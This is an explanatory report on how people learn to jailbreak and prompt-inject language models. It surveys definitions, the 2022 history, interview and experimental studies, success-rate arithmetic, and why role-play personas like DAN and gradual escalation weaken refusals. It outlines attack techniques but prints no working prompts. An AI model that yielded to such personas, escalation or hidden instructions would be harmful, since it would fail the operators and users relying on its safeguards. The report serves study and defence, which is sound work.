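# How people learn and share the skill of manipulating language models

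## What attacking a language model means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models to answer questions, translate, write and carry out tasks. They also train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. In this report, attacking a language model means writing text that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse, or that diverts it from the job its operator gave it.

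The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on language models by what the attacker controls. Some attackers tamper with the data a company trains on or with the model's internal parameters, which takes technical skill and the right access. Others can only type messages to the model or edit a web page that it may later read, and people without programming skill developed their techniques using these two methods.

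### One stream of text

A person using a chatbot sees separate turns, but the model receives a single long string of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this string as containing the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and the contents of any page or file it has fetched. Software cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token until the reply is complete. The model has only this string and what training fixed in its parameters to work from, so if someone deletes an earlier turn from the string, the model has no record of it.

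When a shop puts a chatbot on its website, the shop is the operator. Its software begins the string with a system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. This one might tell the model to answer questions about garden tools and keep its replies short. The customer's question comes next, then the text of any product page the model looks up, then the model's answer, and then the customer's next question.

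The string is divided by labels made of special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved entries in a model's vocabulary that carry structure and no linguistic content. One label marks the start of the user's turn, another the start of the assistant's, and others mark the system prompt, material from outside tools and, in newer models, the model's private reasoning. The provider's software inserts these labels. If a user types one out by hand, the software normally breaks it up into ordinary characters.

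The labels are supposed to determine who has authority. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat a fetched web page as information, not as instructions. In OpenAI's version of this ranking, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command, every instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails when instructions conflict.

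This ranking grew out of a workaround. Ye and colleagues recount that in 2020 a user who sent an arithmetic problem to OpenAI's model GPT-3 might get another problem back, because the model continued the text. Users learned to lay out their requests like a play script, with a speaker's name before each line, so that an answer became the most likely continuation. ChatGPT's software later inserted the speakers' names automatically and prevented users from changing them. The labels are therefore a convention that the model has learned but can fail to follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C writes that the model has no concept of instructions or data and only predicts the next token.

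### Where refusals come from

A model's first and longest stage of training teaches it to predict text from the internet, and it picks up harmful abilities as well as useful ones. Developers then adjust it. In the sequence NIST describes, the model first learns to imitate examples of good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model is trained further to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the April 2025 version of its rules for model behaviour that the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or extra caution.

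Safety training makes a language model tend to refuse certain requests, but it does not remove the model's ability to answer them. An attacker who finds text that doesn't trigger a refusal may still get the answer.

Many developers therefore add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) has followed one such system, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes rules for what content it permits and restricts, uses them to generate artificial examples, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The output classifier scores a reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. NIST warns that attackers can also target classifiers, and that classifiers may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

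### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Suppose a publisher builds a chatbot for readers of detective novels and trains it never to give away an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks for a letter in which the retired detective looks back on the case, and the chatbot writes one that names the murderer. It gave the answer because the second request did not resemble the ones it had learned to refuse.

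Prompt injection is text that makes a model ignore its operator's instructions and follow the attacker's. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, a florist's website might use a model to turn customers' notes into rhymes for greeting cards, and a customer might tell it to write a recipe for onion soup instead. If the model provides the recipe, the injection has worked, even though developers don't train models to refuse requests for recipes.

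An injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model reads during a task. Suppose a gardener asks an assistant to summarise a web page about tulips. The page's author has added a line in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to finish with a limerick about cheese, so the gardener's summary ends with one. David C gives the more serious example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's model will approve it for interview. In both cases the user is the victim, and the attacker is a stranger who may never use the system. The more the model can do on the user's behalf, such as sending email, the more damage an attack can cause.

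Specialists distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking in different ways. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attempt to defeat the safety filters in the model itself. NIST uses a broader category, "direct prompting attacks", which includes both jailbreaks and direct injections. According to SC Media, the security organisation OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaking in 2023, but by 2025 had widened the definition and separated direct from indirect forms more clearly. Some attacks are both, as when a user's message imitates a system prompt to unlock forbidden content.

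It can be unclear whether something counts as a jailbreak, as a case from June 2026 shows. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, had seen the report behind the order. By her account, researchers gave Fable 5 flawed code and asked for a security review, which it refused. They then asked it to repair the code, which it did, and through further manual steps they turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass, while Anthropic spoke of a potential narrow jailbreak. Whether it was one depends on what the refusal was meant to prevent. The repair request bypassed the restriction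 if Anthropic wanted to stop the model from finding flaws in code, but hardly did so if Anthropic wanted only to prevent attacks.

### Red teaming and the measurement of success

Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does, so a red teamer and a criminal may send a model the same text. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of early practitioners, traces the term to war games, in which the red team plays the enemy so that its own side can learn.

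The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal under a stated rule for judging success. If testers make 200 attempts on the detective-novel chatbot and 30 replies name the murderer, the rate is 15 per cent. If the rule also required the motive, the same replies would probably give a lower rate.

A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading. If every attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers need not rely on luck, because they can change their approach after each failure. This helps explain why, as Ye and colleagues point out, leading models from late 2025 scored almost perfectly on standard tests of prompt injection, which use fixed lists of attacks, while skilled human red teamers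 got through nearly 100 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's trial of its prototype classifiers shows how much a result depends on the rule for counting success. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the system, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many different forbidden requests, so it counted a success only if a single jailbreak drew detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Nobody found one. Willison was disappointed by this choice of target, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. His objection is fair, because participants could have had any number of partial successes without changing the result.

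### An attack in ordinary language

Earlier kinds of hacking were harder for beginners than attacking a language model. Removing a manufacturer's controls from a mobile phone took specialist knowledge, as did invisibly altering a photograph so that an image-recognition program would mislabel it. Inie and colleagues observe that attacks requiring little skill, such as disguising words to get past a spam filter, also had small effects.

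An attack on a chat model is a piece of prose. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) compared GPT-3 prompts to writing assignments for a middle-school pupil, and an attack can be just as plain. The model's reply is also prose, so the attacker, or anyone who sees a screenshot, can judge within seconds whether the attempt worked. A beginner therefore gets quick feedback without a teacher and can show the result to people who know nothing about computing.

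Inie and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants from varied backgrounds. People with no computing training or expertise in language models produced effective jailbreaks, which supports the idea that outsiders can do this. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often, which suggests that skill still helps.

### The events of late 2022

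In May 2022, before prompt injection had its current name, Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble reported it to OpenAI as "command injection", according to Wikipedia. It drew public attention that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, and the passage contained an order to ignore the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain a trick.

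The next day, 12 September, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, and Willison hoped for a similar remedy for prompt injection. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no reliable remedy. By April 2023 he thought that separating commands from other text was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the existing design of language models. David C was no more hopeful in December 2025, and advised organisations to limit the damage an injection can do, since they may never be able to prevent injections entirely.

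On 15 September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Members of the public soon began manipulating it for fun. They got it to repeat its own instructions, and one person got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The attacks appeared publicly alongside the bot's answers, so anyone could see how it was done.

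Before ChatGPT, people had mostly used GPT-3 through tools for developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT free at the end of November 2022, and within a week Willison (2022) judged it by far the most accessible interface to such a model that he had seen, in *A new AI game*. Users posted many screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, including some built on a persona named "Do Anything Now". Inie and colleagues report that public demonstrations of failures appeared within hours each time a major company released a new model. The blog Astral Codex Ten described a familiar routine in which a company tries to stop its chatbot from saying offensive things and journalists try to trick it into saying them. Now anyone with an internet connection could try to trick a chatbot too. The indirect form of attack followed in 2023, when Kai Greshake and his colleagues described attacks that reached models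 through material other than the user's own messages.

### Who the attackers are

Four groups of attackers appear throughout the rest of this report. Hobbyists attack models out of curiosity or for fun, and often post what they find. Contestants attack them under set rules, for points or prizes. Paid testers work for the developers, as staff or contractors, or collect rewards for the weaknesses they report. Criminals want the forbidden output to use or sell. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* mentions two chatbots without the usual restraints, WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers advertised in online hacking circles.

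One person may belong to several of these groups. In late 2025, Ye and colleagues devised an attack for a red-teaming contest run by OpenAI, won the contest, and then wrote an academic paper based on the attack. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, developers without enough red teamers of their own consulted the collections that a few prolific hobbyists had put online. The distinction between hobbyists and criminals is harder to check because it relies largely on what people say about themselves. Everyone Inie and colleagues interviewed denied wanting to do harm, but the researchers concede that an interviewee who had broken the law would probably not have told them.

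## How practitioners develop a feel for a model

The people who began attacking chatbots in late 2022 had no textbook, so they learned by sending a message, reading the reply and sending another. Much of what they learned is tacit knowledge, which a practitioner can use but cannot fully put into words. This makes the skill hard to study, because an attacker who explains a success may leave out what made it work.

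### The learning loop

An attacker begins with a guess about how a model responds to different kinds of text. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator listed what he looks for first in an unfamiliar system: whether it will play a role, how it writes poems and songs, whether it can convert between languages or codes, and what its system prompt might be. Most of this is ordinary use, and it gives him an idea of what the model does readily before he asks for anything it would refuse.

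The next step is to try a request. When the detective-novel chatbot declines to name the murderer, its response offers clues about the obstacle. If it replies that it never reveals endings, it has probably detected that the reader wants the ending. If it replies that it doesn't know the novel, the obstacle may be something else. If it starts describing the last chapter and stops in mid-sentence, a classifier safeguard may have cut it off. The reader then makes a new guess and varies the request. Changing everything at once may work sooner, but changing one thing at a time shows which change made the difference. When a version succeeds, the reader keeps it and tries it on another novel.

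In interviews with Inie and colleagues, one person described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error", in which he could spend an hour or two on something he had not meant to try. Another traced each fault in a reply back to the wording that had caused it. The researchers compare this to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner explores, makes a move and tests a hypothesis all at once. The interviewees also used the models to learn vocabulary, play games and find a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, and the researchers count this everyday use as experience that an attacker can draw on.

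The loop depends on the attacker knowing whether an attempt has worked. That is easy to judge with a rude poem but harder with a secret, since a model can make up a plausible one. Some interviewees wrote the system prompt themselves, so they knew what the model was supposed to hide and could check its answer. Pliny told VentureBeat that the hardest systems were those that limited his input, such as voice-only ones, and those that wiped the whole conversation when a filter was triggered. Wiping the conversation may make attacks harder partly because it also removes the reply the attacker would have learned from.

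### Twenty-eight interviews

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 practitioners by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and published their study in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews totaled 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour per person. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

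During the first interview, the researchers noticed that the conversation became much more productive when they had a concrete example to discuss, so they began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, explaining as they went. They chose this think-aloud method to bring out tacit knowledge, because people make choices as they work that they would never think to mention in answer to a question.

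Their approach, grounded theory, builds an explanation from interviews rather than testing a hypothesis. Three researchers, one of whom had been an early interviewee, attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages, sorted the labels into 16 categories and used those to define the activity. They mostly avoided counting how many people did what, reasoning that a method used by a single person is still a way of doing the work. The study is therefore good evidence of what practitioners did, but not of how common or effective each method was.

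The definition has five parts. Attackers look for the model's limits by trying to make it do something its creators did not want. They have no malicious intent. They write the prompts themselves instead of using programs. The work is a team effort, even among people who had never met, because they adapted what others posted and were careful to give credit. It also calls for an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to try combinations without knowing why they work.

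Two of these traits partly result from the study's design. The researchers set out to study people who wrote prompts by hand, so "manual" was partly a selection criterion. They also looked for people who shared their attacks openly, which someone attacking models for criminal gain would rarely do.

The interviews also produced a classification of 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five categories. The technique names mostly came from the interviewees, and the strategy names from the researchers.

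| Category | Strategies | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | The notation, apparent status or tone of the text |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | The argument, with moves that might also sway a person |
| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | The rules of an imagined setting |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | The genre, the plot or the speaker |
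| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | The conditions of the attempt, for instance by repeating it or by asking the model for suggestions |

Few of these strategies require programming. Encoding and some forms of prompt injection can, but most of the others draw on what people learn from reading, arguing and telling stories. The scattershot strategy can involve only pressing the button that generates another reply.

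The sample was narrow. Of the 28 interviewees, 24 gave their gender as male, and only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to take part. Half had a graduate degree, and employers included Microsoft and Google. A few had left education after high school or described themselves as self-taught, so the study shows that a person could enter the field without formal training. But the researchers recruited the most visible people and then the people they recommended, which would tend to miss both those who tried jailbreaking without success and gave up, and those who were good at it but kept quiet.

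### Fortresses, objects and potions

Interviewees had no common name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others suggested scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues collected the metaphors people used because a metaphor can help people reason about something unfamiliar, but can also influence their reasoning without their noticing.

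The most common metaphor was a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass. The next most common was an object in space, which the attacker pushes in some direction or backs into a corner. Less often, people described the model as a vehicle to hijack, a material to bend, a deity to invoke, or a cake with morality baked into it.

The two most common metaphors suggest different ways of working. A fortress wall either holds or gives way, so a refusal looks like failure. Someone who thinks of pushing an object can treat a partial answer as progress and try again. The second metaphor is arguably closer to how refusal works, since safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse that varies with the wording of the request. It also helps practitioners learn more from trial and error, because they can use partial answers as feedback.

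Alchemy is a metaphor for the attacker's own ignorance. Several people spoke of having a toolbox, but one objected that you know what a tool is for, while he had something more like a "pile of powders and potions" and no idea what was in them. He liked the language of magic because it reminded him that he did not understand what he was playing with, and stopped him from believing his own hype.

### Fragile prompts and scattered notes

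Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it. Developers kept updating their models, and interviewees saw methods stop working from one week to the next during the study. One was surprised that the classic form of prompt injection seemed to fail completely against Anthropic's model, which suggested to him that the technique had a lifespan of less than a year. By the time the study was published, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models.

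Techniques went out of date sooner than strategies did. A particular persona or phrase might stop working while the general idea of moving a request into fiction remained useful. Practitioners therefore have reason to value a feel for the model over a stock of prompts, since someone who understands why a prompt worked has a better chance of writing its replacement. But Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. When people reported that a prompt had stopped working, he said, "a few retries or a couple of word changes" got it working again. This is his own account of his work, but if it is right, some of the prompts people thought had stopped working still worked some of the time.

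Most of the practitioners Inie and colleagues interviewed had no system for keeping records, and many said they ought to have one. One scored different models in a spreadsheet, but most kept their notes in phone apps, assorted documents and their heads. The community's shared knowledge was scattered across the internet in screenshots. An attacker who saves only the successes cannot easily tell whether a change of wording helped or the last try was lucky.

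### What beginners managed

The interviews covered people who were already committed to the activity, but the 92-person experiment that Inie and colleagues summarise included beginners. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Don't Listen To Me*, which won a distinguished paper award at the USENIX Security conference. All the participants had used ChatGPT before, and each rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 who chose 5 or less as "novices" and the 46 who chose 6 or more as "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their attempts.

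The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants worked alone and made as many attempts as they liked. They had to keep each attempt to a single conversation, so that earlier messages would not influence later replies.

Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the experts simply asked the model for what they wanted, and all of them failed. Then 21 novices made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and failed again. The experts mostly skipped this stage. Forty-one of them imitated well-known jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same names and keywords.

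The novices who got further came up with a wider variety of approaches, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind to copy. Some independently arrived at kinds of disguise already circulating online. Others presented the request as a way of keeping people safe, a type the researchers had not found among the 448 jailbreak prompts they had collected from forums and websites. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed reply. Prior knowledge saved people from unproductive first attempts and gave them material to start from, but it may also have narrowed what they tried.

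Human annotators scored the replies, and the researchers compared participants by their best and total scores. Experts more often reached the top scores and generally had higher totals, while some novices got only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), although an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues write that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". That was true of many novices, but it leaves out the experts' advantage, whose cause is unclear. The experts may have written better prompts, or they may have kept trying for longer. Both measures tend to rise with the number of attempts, since each extra try could improve the best score and add to the total. Expertise was also self-reported, few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, and everyone made one request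 of one model, which newer models have long since replaced.

### Intuition or persistence

Pliny, who runs a large community of jailbreakers, said in Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) that writing jailbreak prompts is "99% intuition". He also talked about forming a bond with a model and exploring with it, and Latent Space's episode notes summarized his view as "99% intuition and bonding with the model". He said that technical knowledge helps a little with writing prompts and matters more in other security work. He relies on intuition, he explained, because he nearly always works through a chat window and cannot see the layers of software behind it.

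The percentage is a figure of speech, but other practitioners describe something similar. One told Inie and colleagues that much of the work was making snap judgments about which techniques would succeed. The researchers also treat intuition and experience as essential to the work.

A simpler explanation is that people like Pliny succeed because they keep trying after others have stopped. Some of the evidence comes from Pliny himself, who told VentureBeat that he could be "obsessively persistent" and attributed his expertise to creativity, watching for patterns and practice.

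The two explanations overlap, since someone who has read thousands of refusals will probably have formed expectations about the next one, and intuition may come largely from persistence. But they predict different results when an experienced practitioner tries a new model. If intuition explains the practitioner's success, their first few attempts should work more often than a beginner's. If persistence explains it, each attempt should have about the same chance of working whoever makes it, and the experienced practitioner will just make more of them.

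Yu and colleagues built a program to rework 766 failed prompts from their experiment. One model reworded each prompt and another scored the results, for up to 100 rounds. The program turned 729 of the prompts, or 95 per cent, into successes against GPT-3.5. No human intuition guided the individual attempts, but the program relied on human knowledge as well as persistence, because it applied three kinds of change that the researchers had identified by studying successful jailbreaks. The 37 prompts it failed to convert were short, direct requests, which the researchers thought needed an additional idea, such as a fictional setting.

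After the experiment, their participants suggested two strategies that nobody had tried, each with a plausible explanation of why it would work. The researchers tested both briefly and had little success. One was to approach the forbidden request in small steps, which had worked for some of Inie's interviewees. A sound general idea is evidently not enough, and the attacker also has to carry it out well on the particular model.

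Some attackers seem to need little patience or feel for the model. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the security research group Cisco Talos studied prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers and published its findings in August 2026. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated tricks. This is a second-hand report from a company that sells AI services, and it concerns people using coding agents and chat models, whose requests may have looked much like legitimate security work. Requests that developers guard more closely may well take more effort. Still, the report is evidence against the idea that a successful attack is by itself a sign of skill.

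### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Persistence can rival skill because small chances of success add up quickly over repeated tries. If each independent try has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 3 per cent per try, that chance is about 50 per cent after 23 tries and about 95 per cent after 100.

A more skilful attacker with a 10 per cent chance per try would need only 7 tries for an even chance of success and 29 for a 95 per cent chance. That skill saves a good deal of work, but the final screenshot doesn't show it. Speed isn't conclusive evidence of skill either. Pliny posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after the company unveiled it in May 2024. Someone making one try every two minutes could make 120 tries in that time and, with a 3 per cent chance on each, would have a 97 per cent chance of success.

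Real tries are not independent, however, and the real odds can be better or worse than if they were, partly because prompts vary in quality. Suppose that one prompt in ten has a 30 per cent chance of working and the other nine have no chance. The average is still 3 per cent, and someone who writes a fresh prompt every time still has an even chance of success after 23 tries. Someone who picks one prompt and sends it 23 times has only about a 10 per cent chance, and going on to 100 barely improves it, because nine times out of ten the chosen prompt can't work.

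A prompt's success rate measures how the model responds to that prompt, not how it behaves in general. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues complained about people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get toxic text 12 times and conclude that the model is 12 per cent toxic.

Learning makes later tries more likely to succeed. If an attacker starts with a 3 per cent chance of success and gains one percentage point after every failure, the chance of having succeeded passes 50 per cent on the tenth try and 95 per cent on the twenty-second. A fairly small amount of learning can therefore replace many blind attempts.

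Text already in a conversation can make later attempts worse. One interviewee found that once a story had werewolves in it, he could only get rid of them by undoing back to a point before they appeared. This is why starting again in a clean session is one of the 35 techniques. Between conversations, the developer may also hinder later attempts by changing the model or acting against the user's account. By 2024, Pliny had received several warnings from providers but no bans.

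### Separating skill from volume

To find out how much skill contributes, a researcher would have to give experienced attackers and beginners the same request, model version, number of tries, time and rule for success, and log every failure. If experienced attackers have a feel for models, they should succeed more often on the first few tries, especially with a model that is new to everyone. If people learn during the session, their success rate per try should climb. If success depended only on the number of tries, that rate would stay flat and be about the same in both groups.

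A researcher could also test intuition without having anyone attack a model, by showing people unfamiliar prompts and asking which ones will work. An expert with good judgment should predict this better than a beginner. Another test would be to replay an expert's attempts in shuffled order, each in a new conversation. If the successes came just as early, the expert's interpretation of each refusal would have contributed little beyond the wording of the prompts.

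The instructions would also have to match. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found large differences in how organisers briefed the attackers. Some organisers told them only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a specific risk and defined it at length. Participants ranged from lay people to licensed professionals and had from thirty minutes to two weeks.

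The researchers then used an AI model as the attacker and varied only its instructions, in 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm. Success rates were also higher with very broad or very specific descriptions of the risk than with those in between. The attacker's abilities never changed, so none of these differences reflected skill. People may react to instructions differently than a model does, but the result is reason enough to distrust comparisons between groups that received different briefings.

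The same simulations offer some support for persistence. The attacker's prompts failed as first written, so Feffer and colleagues added a procedure that refines each prompt over several rounds.

Existing studies of people meet only some of these conditions. Yu's participants shared a task, a model and a briefing, but each decided when to stop. Competitions come closer because they give all entrants the same targets and rules. The hobbyists' own records help little because screenshots of successes don't show how many attempts came before each one.

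Counting successes on a fixed request would also leave out part of what professionals do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a professional red team's account of its work, lists tasks that need human judgment, including deciding which risks to investigate, designing attacks on a whole system and recognising kinds of harm not yet defined. Red teamers also have to judge how a reply might come across in different contexts, and whether it makes them uncomfortable. Researchers who give every participant the same forbidden question have already made most of these decisions.

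## Role-play and gradual escalation

Some jailbreaks resemble ways of persuading a person. In role-play, the attacker gives the model a character or a story in which the forbidden answer would be natural. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with requests that almost any model would answer and moves towards the forbidden one over several messages. Developers were still reporting in 2026 that models were vulnerable to both.

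### The "Do Anything Now" persona

The best-known role-play jailbreak began circulating soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users told the chatbot to answer as "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a second AI not bound by OpenAI's rules. As OpenAI changed its models, users kept revising the prompt in response.

DAN soon had many imitators. For *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) took four leading jailbreaks in April 2023 from a website where users shared and rated them, choosing two by votes and two by the site's own score. All four used DAN-style role-play. Rankings on one website reflect popularity as well as success, but they suggest that within five months the persona had become hobbyists' favourite form of jailbreak.

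The original DAN prompt also outlasted the models it was written for. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which students in Rome still used it against a small Italian model, and it worked in 7 of 22 conversations. That is little evidence of how DAN would do against a leading model.

### Why an assigned character weakens refusals

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims are usually compatible. Wei and colleagues proposed that many jailbreaks work by bringing them into conflict, so that the model's training to be helpful favours a different reply from its training to refuse. They called this conflict competing objectives.

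Suppose a reader asks the detective-novel chatbot to play a butler who can't keep a secret, and then asks the butler who did it. Most of that request is a harmless instruction about how to speak, and developers train models to follow harmless instructions. Once the model has started replying as the butler, it is likely to stay in character, because characters in the novels it learned from rarely break off mid-scene to explain that a policy forbids them to answer. The model's training to refuse has to outweigh both its tendency to follow harmless instructions and its tendency to stay in character.

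On this account, DAN works the same way. Its many instructions about the character exploit the model's training to obey, and its rule that answers be labeled with the character's name exploits the model's tendency to continue a script. An actor can play a poisoner without harming anyone, but a chatbot produces only words, and dangerous instructions are just as usable when it writes them in character.

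Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training method itself. The method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, maximises a score of roughly this form:

score = R − βD + γP

R is the rating a reply gets from the model of human preferences. D measures how far the model has drifted from the version it started as, P measures how well it still predicts ordinary text, and β and γ set how much D and P count. Refusing a dangerous request raises R, but D and P keep the model close to its earlier version, which would have continued the role-play. Training therefore ends in a compromise between refusing and continuing, and building a larger model doesn't remove the terms that cause it.

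To test the explanation, the researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming and changed one feature of a jailbreak at a time. GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the requests when the prompt dictated a cooperative opening for the reply, and 6 per cent when it dictated a neutral greeting. It answered 25 per cent when the prompt set rules that excluded the usual language of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. Without any jailbreak, it answered 3 per cent. These are small numbers (22 per cent of 32 is seven requests), but both differences were in the predicted direction. The evidence about the cause is indirect, because the researchers couldn't inspect how the companies had trained their models. They also counted any answer on the topic as a success, whatever its quality.

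The popular persona prompts varied in effectiveness. One got GPT-4 to answer 75 per cent of the 32 requests and 86 per cent of a larger set of 317, while another got no answers. When the researchers moved the failed persona from the user's message to the system prompt, where it carried the operator's authority, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Inventing a character is evidently not enough by itself, and the most successful persona prompt combined several ways of making a refusal unlikely.

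### Training against personas

Training a model to resist one technique can make that technique much less effective. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3, announced in April 2023, to refuse harmful role-play. The persona that worked best against GPT-4 failed on every request with Claude. They report a success rate of zero for role-play as a whole, although their own results list 9 per cent for one variant that combined a persona with another device.

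This seems to count against the theory of competing objectives. If the conflict is part of the training method, it is surprising that more training could remove nearly all the failures. Perhaps earlier safety training included too few personas, and the extra examples filled the gap. But Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless control request when it came with the same personas. It seems to have learned to reject this type of prompt whether or not the request was harmful. The model became safer but somewhat less helpful, as we would expect if the two goals conflict.

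The protection was also narrow. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods the researchers tried still worked on Claude v1.3. Developers can't extend the same treatment to all fiction, because novelists, teachers and game designers have good reasons to ask for a convincing villain.

### How a conversation can lead past a refusal

A chat model has to interpret each message in the context of the conversation so far, or it couldn't understand a follow-up such as "why?" As a result, a model can refuse a request at the start of a conversation and answer the same request later.

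Suppose the reader of detective novels starts by asking about the mood of the last chapter rather than who the murderer is. Next, the reader asks which suspects the story has cleared by that point, and then how the remaining ones behave. Each question is only slightly more revealing than the one before. By the end, the chatbot's own replies contain nearly everything the reader wanted, and the reader only has to ask for a small addition.

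Suppose each request is scored from 0 to 10 for how much its answer would give away, and a chatbot refuses anything more than 3 points beyond what the conversation already contains. It would refuse a 10 at the outset but answer a 3, a 6, a 9 and then a 10. A chatbot that refused everything above 8, whatever had come before, would stop the attacker at the 9. No real model follows either rule, but the more a model's response depends on how far a request goes beyond the conversation so far, the more an attacker gains by escalating gradually.

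There are reasons to expect real models to lean towards the first rule. Their earlier replies are part of the text they are continuing, so after a run of cooperative replies a sudden refusal is an unlikely continuation, much as it is in the middle of the butler's speech. Safety training may not have prepared them to refuse at that point. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, note that developers often trained models to refuse using short conversations with a single request. The individual messages may also look harmless. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks for testing models, includes prompts that seem benign when sent alone but work as jailbreaks in a longer exchange.

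### Escalation or exhaustion

*SoK* (2026), a systematic study of multi-turn jailbreaks, tested on four models whether a long conversation is enough to wear down refusals, whatever the attacker says. It compared a direct request, a long conversation that didn't build towards the goal, and a conversation of similar length that escalated. The direct request and the aimless conversation had similar success rates. Escalation did better on all four models, however strong their safety training. The study also used a second method, which varied the order of the attacker's strategies, so that its conclusion would not depend on one kind of attack.

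The length of a conversation alone therefore seems to have little effect. This is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated attempts, which concerned separate tries. When someone repeats a request in the same conversation, each refusal adds to a pattern that the model may continue, whereas a new conversation starts without that pattern.

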